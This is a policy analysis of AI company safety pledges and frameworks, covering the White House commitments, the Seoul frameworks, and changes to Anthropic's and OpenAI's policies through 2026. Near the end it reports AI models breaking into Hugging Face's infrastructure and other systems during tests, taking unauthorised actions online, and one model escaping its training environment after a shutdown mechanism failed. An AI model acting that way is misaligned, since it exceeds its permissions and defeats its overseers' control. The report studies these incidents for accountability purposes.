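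Defenders reply that the alternative to a sandbox is rarely strict regulation. New products often fall between rules written for older ones, and Ahern argued in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers* that sandboxes usefully fill that gap for both firms and regulators. A small test also exposes fewer people to a bad product than a full launch would, and it puts a company that might have avoided officials under their supervision. In several of the FCA's tests of automated financial advice, for example, a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations. In one, the firm told customers not to act on their report until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

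Supporters can also point to regulators that acted against their own participants. In September 2024 Utah's Supreme Court decided that the least innovative companies were taking up too much of the office's time. It required every company to show that the sandbox would help it reach Utahns poorly served by the legal market, and ordered those that could not to leave. The sandbox had 51 authorised companies in January 2024, whereas the Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* lists seven. Some may have left for other reasons, such as delays or a new annual fee of $5,000. Still, a regulator that served its participants' interests would be unlikely to expel them. However, some lawyers had opposed the scheme and would face less competition with fewer companies in the sandbox, so they could also have influenced the decision.

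None of these arguments measures capture. Under the two-part test that Wei and colleagues use, a researcher would have to show that a decision harmed the public and that industry influence caused it. Ahern, citing Allen, notes that there is little empirical research on what sandboxes achieve in general. *Exploring how social interactions influence regulators and innovators*, by Alaassar, Mention and Aas, examines how regulators and innovators affect each other in sandboxes, but evidence of influence alone would not show that a decision harmed the public.

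A more direct study would follow firms after they leave the sandbox. If officials inspected or fined former participants less often than similar firms with similar records, that would suggest favouritism. Researchers could also check whether customers' losses rose after a rule changed. In Malaysia, they could compare identity fraud before and after banks began to verify new customers' identities online.

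## 2023 to 2025: AI companies' pledges to governments and the frameworks that followed

Unlike a sandbox, the pledges that governments sought from AI companies in 2023 and 2024 gave officials no power to set conditions or watch what happened. Companies made public promises, carried them out as they saw fit and chose what to publish about the results. Researchers have graded this published material in two large studies, one on the promises companies made to the White House and one on the safety frameworks that followed a pledge in Seoul.

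### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises. The table's right-hand column shows the average score Wang and colleagues later gave the companies' public evidence for each promise.

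| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Restrict access to unreleased weights and watch for theft by insiders | 17% |
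| Outside reporting | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Labelling | Develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits, and their suitable and unsuitable uses | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Public benefit | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public about AI | 35% |

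Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The commitments had no deadlines. Companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. For the September group, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

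A year after the first signatures, the AI news publication Transformer reviewed progress in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told the publication that most were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders to report flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. These programmes arguably still met the commitment because it was so loosely worded.

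OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model before launch, as it had promised, but a whistleblower told the Washington Post that staff rushed the tests through in a week and had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. If that account is right, the tests could hardly have changed the company's decision to launch.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so Wang and colleagues broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each commitment. For the promise on outside reporting, for instance, they checked whether a company offered a bounty or prize for finding weaknesses and whether its existing bounty programme covered AI systems.

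Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest until it agreed. The team accepted only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so the whistleblower's account of GPT-4o could not affect OpenAI's score.

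OpenAI scored highest, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Anthropic satisfied 24 (80%) and Google 23 (77%). Apple came last with four (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Together the companies satisfied 256 of a possible 480, an average of 53%. The published abstract gives 52%.

The companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights, at 17%. Each of the sixteen companies was judged on three indicators, and only eight of the 48 judgements were positive. Eleven companies scored zero. The researchers give Palantir zero in their text but full marks in their chart. If the chart is right, ten companies scored zero and the average was 23%, still the lowest of the eight commitments.

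Labelling had the highest average partly because half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images. Wang and colleagues gave these eight companies full marks, 32 points in total, for a promise that did not apply to them. Without those 32 judgements, the overall average would fall from 53% to 50%. Other promises that fitted badly lowered scores instead. For example, a company that mostly did not develop its own models could still get a zero for failing to document how it protected model weights.

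Every company published information about what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Far fewer could show they had done work with less commercial value. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing, and no company had documented enough work on helping citizens understand the technology.

Some positive judgements were generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that undermined it. They had little choice because the commitment was simply to protect children.

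### Silence, proof and additionality

A zero means there is no public proof that a company acted, though it may have done so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything. Suppose one company lets only 20 vetted engineers access its model weights, and another lets any employee copy them. If neither publishes its rules, both score zero.

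Companies have some reason to keep details of their security secret, because those details would help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that others could disclose more than they do. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft both stated that they kept their models in a secure research environment and controlled who could enter it, and other companies could publish a similar statement at little risk.

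The scores also cannot show whether the pledge led companies to do anything they would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues supplemented their own search with an automated one that covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. A red-teaming exercise from February 2023 could therefore count towards a promise made in July. The study has no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that never signed.

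Comparing companies by when they signed does not solve this problem, because the comparison works only if the early group has time to change before the others join. The first two groups signed two months apart, and the third consisted of Apple alone. The July group's higher scores could easily be a selection effect, as the researchers suspect.

The same doubt applies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum's published technical advice on keeping voluntary commitments may have helped them. But its members are OpenAI, Anthropic and four of the world's largest technology companies, which probably had more staff to do safety work and write about it.

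A better study would apply the same 30 indicators to evidence from before July 2023 and to similar companies that did not sign. Suppose a signatory went from meeting 15 indicators to 25, while a comparable non-signatory went from 15 to 22. The difference-in-differences estimate of the pledge's effect would then be three indicators, not ten. This study would still measure only what companies published, and their practices might have changed more or less than that.

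### Three changes to the design of a pledge

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such pledges. The first is to word commitments precisely, with a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For example, a promise to red-team could state how much testing a company must do and who must do it. The two researchers who scored the companies initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgements, largely because the commitments were ambiguously worded.

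They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company or its role in the industry. The White House did this in 2024, when it negotiated a separate set of pledges against AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different kinds of platforms.

Finally, they want the public to be able to verify that companies keep their promises. Six months after signing, companies could publish a report that matches each action to a commitment and explains which actions they would not have taken without the pledge. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Such reports would provide evidence about some of the zeros, but that evidence would still come only from the company, which has an obvious interest in claiming that the pledge changed its behaviour. Third parties could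 verify what the company had done, and an assessment from before the pledge would help show whether its behaviour had changed.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Unlike the White House pledge, the commitments required companies to produce a specific document by a set date. The text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names sixteen signatories. Nine had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

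Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. In the framework, it would:

- assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
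- set out what it would do if a model reached one.

The signatories' strongest promise was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. They also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they carried it out, and explain what part outsiders played in checking it. They could change their approach if they published their reasons.

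The main weakness was that each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company could meet its commitment by setting a threshold too high for any of its models to ever reach.

### Which companies published a framework

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The table groups all twenty companies using METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from the months after the deadline.

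| What the company had published | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM had summarised how it already managed AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

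Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Naver and Magic did so later in 2024. Meta published on 3 February 2025. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and xAI followed in the days around the deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, so none of the twelve companies was more than weeks late, although xAI had published only a draft and did not release its final version until August.

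None of the missing companies published a framework that year. METR counted the same twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues listed the same six companies without one in a 2026 revision of their study. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to regulators.

The timing is some evidence that the pledge led companies to do things they would not otherwise have done. Several companies that had gone years without a framework published one within days of the governments' deadline. The pledge probably explains why they published then, and may explain why some published at all. It cannot explain the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published before the pledge, or the one Magic published before signing it. Six signatories missed the deadline, so a public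 promise was not enough for every company.

Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the pledge. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original sixteen signatories shortly after the deadline. It reported in a press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), that most had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not.

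METR's comparison of the documents supports the same conclusion. The table shows which frameworks contain each of three things the Seoul pledge called for, along with each framework's overall score from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
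| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twelve frameworks contain all three. The Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds by something other than capability, so a "no" in the first column is not always a breach. A framework with no conditions for halting development is harder to excuse, because the companies had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

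### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling and her co-authors did their assessment at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They took their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, then weighted the resulting 780 scores by importance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

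These figures cannot be compared with the scores for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate evidence that a company had kept a fairly general promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues measured each document against an ideal that they describe as aspirational. OpenAI's 83% in the first study and 33% in the second therefore do not mean that its conduct got worse.

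It is more informative to compare the frameworks with the best that companies had already written. The researchers combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%, three times the median. To see how this works, suppose company A scores 60% on testing and 10% on audits, while company B scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 35% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 55%.

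The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that adopted every best practice there would score 75%, but the median was 20%. Only Anthropic described in any detail a dedicated executive responsible for these risks, and seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. Other industries have used such arrangements for decades, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research.

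Some of the other gaps may be harder to close. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed.

The 54% figure may overstate what is practical. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers class as leading in capability. A company with weaker models can promise a great deal if it does not expect its models to reach its own thresholds. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest in one result, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

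Companies' rankings also depend on what is graded. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta had written more explicit promises about how it would model threats and monitor released systems, which is a reason to rate its document highly but not enough to conclude that Meta is the safer company.

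One comparison between the two studies suggests that asking companies for a document has some value. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of how Meta, Cohere or Nvidia protected model weights. All three have since published frameworks that address the subject. Amazon, which had met one of the three indicators, now devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards it uses. The Seoul pledge may have led companies to publish information that they had not published under the White House pledge, although Meta's account is thin and none of this shows that security improved.

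### Why "may consider" is hard to break

If a developer promises to stop training a model that passes a certain test, anyone who learns that the model passed and training continued can show that the developer broke its promise. A developer that writes only that it "may consider" stopping can continue training without breaking its promise. Even if it never considered stopping, that would be hard to prove, because the only evidence would be in its managers' conversations.

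Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the frameworks, including in passages about pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the judgement and the response to the company. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to contact law enforcement "immediately", but in the final version it wrote "we may notify", so it could tell nobody about a serious incident without breaking that commitment.

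Vague thresholds have a similar effect. Many frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model provides "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining "meaningful". A few are more exact. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could at least argue about whether a model had reached that threshold.

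Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors' models. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the model could fall below that threshold if a rival's were equally dangerous. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model without them. If several companies reason this way, each can use the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own.

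These kinds of discretion reinforce each other. Suppose tests show that a model helps novices make a biological weapon somewhat more than a web search does. Depending on its framework, the developer might decide that the help is not meaningful, that a rival's model already offers as much, or that its leaders accept the remaining risk. It could then release the model without violating its commitments, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had violated them.

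Flexible wording is reasonable in some respects. Nobody knows which safeguards will work best against capabilities that do not exist yet, and a rigid rule could force a company to spend effort on the wrong danger. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors keep weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. But it is much less suitable when governments want to hold the company to the framework, as they increasingly do now that some laws refer to these documents.

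When a company makes a specific promise, outsiders can check whether it has followed through. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues identified this as a failure to follow through.

### Whether the frameworks change what companies do

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) describes the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but says their effectiveness is uncertain. Most are recent, and outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply. There is little evidence on how far companies keep their commitments, what prevents them from doing so, or how the frameworks fit into their other decisions about risk.

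The frameworks also cover only some of the harm that AI can do. Most deal with weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. They give less attention to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without consent, although people already use AI to make such images. A company could follow its framework perfectly without affecting these harms.

The strongest evidence of changed practice comes from 2025. Several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is how an if-then commitment should work, and it goes further than publishing a document. The commitments later faced harder tests, and some companies weakened their promises to pause.

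Having a framework is not a reliable sign of good conduct overall. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of evidence. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest grade. The three companies that failed were Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, of which only xAI had published a framework by early 2026. These grades are reviewers' judgements about a handful of companies, so they cannot isolate the effect of a framework.

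Even the precautions developers took in 2025 do not prove that the frameworks changed their behavior. A developer that found its model might help someone build a biological weapon would have had other reasons to add safeguards, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. To attribute the safeguards to the framework, a researcher would need records showing whether managers had planned to release the model sooner or with weaker protection, who objected, and whether the written threshold was the deciding factor.

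## 2025 and 2026: company safety frameworks when keeping them became costly

Anthropic's own account of the stricter safeguards it introduced in May 2025 is the closest thing to such records. Those safeguards turned out to be manageable. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced decisions that could require bigger sacrifices, such as whether to delay a model or stop training one.

### Safeguards that Anthropic credits to its policy

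Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model might help people with modest resources and expertise make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic had to move from ASL-2 safeguards to the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which meant making the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to the relevant models in May 2025. Its main new defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, which scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and the costs were reasonable.

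Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy works, but an older document supports the part of its account that connects the policy to its classifiers. The company published a plan for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it applied the safeguards, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The plan already included classifiers, closer analysis of past conversations and quick repair of newly discovered jailbreaks.

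It is harder to judge whether Anthropic would have added these safeguards without a policy. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes, but it could also mean that any large developer with such a model would have added them. The policy's most likely effect was on timing, because staff had to treat the safeguards as a condition of launch.

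Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet in the same month it first applied the standard. From 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. A company that could keep out hackers but not a skilled, dishonest employee could now meet the standard. An auditor who compared Anthropic's security only with the current text would have missed the change.

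A smaller precedent came in 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The table lists all nine versions of the policy. Anthropic (2026) still listed the last one as current on 2 December 2026.

| Version | In force from | Notable change |
|---|---|---|
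| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised a pause if safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widened an exception for reckless rivals; allowed six months between tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added risk reports and a roadmap |
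| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still in force in December 2026 |

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

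Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic's pause commitment had never been unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause back to the policy's first version. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Many people nevertheless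 thought the pause commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

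The second reason was that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, although Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

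All three stem from the problem in Askell and colleagues' model of a race, where the only careful company loses to a rival that cuts corners. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. But any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also implies that Anthropic should press hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that it was doing less of this than its own argument required.

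The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Suppose that declaring it would delay a launch and cost $500 million, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of later proving that the company should have declared it. Staying silent is then cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $5 billion. This incentive can influence even honest managers, who can sincerely favour the interpretation that lets the launch go ahead when test results are ambiguous.

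One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

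This timing does not show that the determination was wrong. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. It therefore did some of the work the threshold would have required, without having to decide that the model had reached that threshold.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option to a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, removing the commitment changed the company's conduct less than the new wording suggests.

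Part of the loss remains, because an actual pause would have been a credible warning that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Williams and Freund doubt that the public would react as strongly if Anthropic launched a model alongside a report calling the risk unacceptable. They also worry that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

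### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also kept an executive who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. But it turned its commitment to protect later models against theft by powerful states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

The main additions were risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including models it uses only internally if they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. The roadmap lists explicitly nonbinding public goals. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards if it could do so at a comparable cost.

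Anthropic has so far followed through on much of this. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long analysis of whether its models could covertly cause harm. Some of the roadmap's goals were easy to meet. Anthropic met one by April simply by launching several ambitious security research projects. A more demanding goal was to build an internal method that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April.

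The red-teaming goal shows that a non-binding target can be specific enough to check. But Anthropic wrote the goal and judged the result itself, and would have faced only embarrassment if it had missed. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered an exceptionally capable model and the public version left out a great deal. Version 3.2 partly fixed this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint company directors, request a review in other cases.

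### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally as they approached their danger thresholds. Some had made their promises conditional on what competitors did.

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the top grade was only a C+, which went to Anthropic, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, one of the three companies that failed, fell from fourth to seventh. No company scored above C- for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control.

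The grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only averages, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Axios noted that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. Mistral, which also failed, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. The objection may be fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework.

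The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The index also reports that it is often unclear who could enforce a framework, which matters whatever the framework promises. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

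### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Separately, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, the company announced that it had slowed training, citing both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

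The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it tightened and tested its research environments. Afterwards, it continued smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold.

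OpenAI also accepted a continuing demand on its computing power. Liu's (2026) article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes a new system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI's business. Liu relays reports that investors were disappointed with the company's revenue, which had grown 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, so most of the commercial cost lay in the future.

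OpenAI's framework probably contributed to the pause, since the company cited the framework's threshold and the evidence about Astra triggered stricter internal requirements. It is much less clear that the framework was decisive. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) both presented the pause mainly as a response to a model that had got out of control. Even without a framework, a company whose models had just attacked another firm would have had good reason to secure its laboratories.

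The incident could easily explain a two-week pause to secure research environments. The threshold may have mattered more for the largest run, which OpenAI kept on hold for longer and could have produced an even more capable model. But OpenAI gave the two reasons together, so outsiders cannot tell what it would have done about Astra without the break-in.

The whole industry was also under pressure. Liu reports that Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models during safety tests that July. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test.

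Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Liu noted that outsiders could hardly tell a pause for safety from one for poor results. OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned, but only third-party verification of its training records could establish why it had paused.

About a month after the announcement, OpenAI had to pause training again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model had escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September and that a mechanism for shutting it down had failed. OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape. The company had now stopped training twice after something went wrong, whereas a threshold is meant to make a developer act beforehand.

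### Anthropic declares a threshold reached

Anthropic's new policy was also tested that autumn. The policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace at which AI capabilities improve doubles and AI's own contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has already observed.

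In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that the acceleration was less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

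METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the private evidence.

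Anthropic was selling shares to the public at the time and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of its prospectus. In the 2 November version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model did not appear to have met the threshold. In the 10 November version, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

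This is some evidence for Anthropic's claim that the old policy discouraged such declarations. Once declaring a threshold no longer risked triggering a pause, the company declared one based on a forecast, without waiting for a model that clearly passed it. However, companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may explain the disclosure just as well as the policy does. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

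The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it might have under the old policy, which called for a pause on reaching a threshold without the necessary safeguards. The new policy requires the company to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. These include keeping central records of critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

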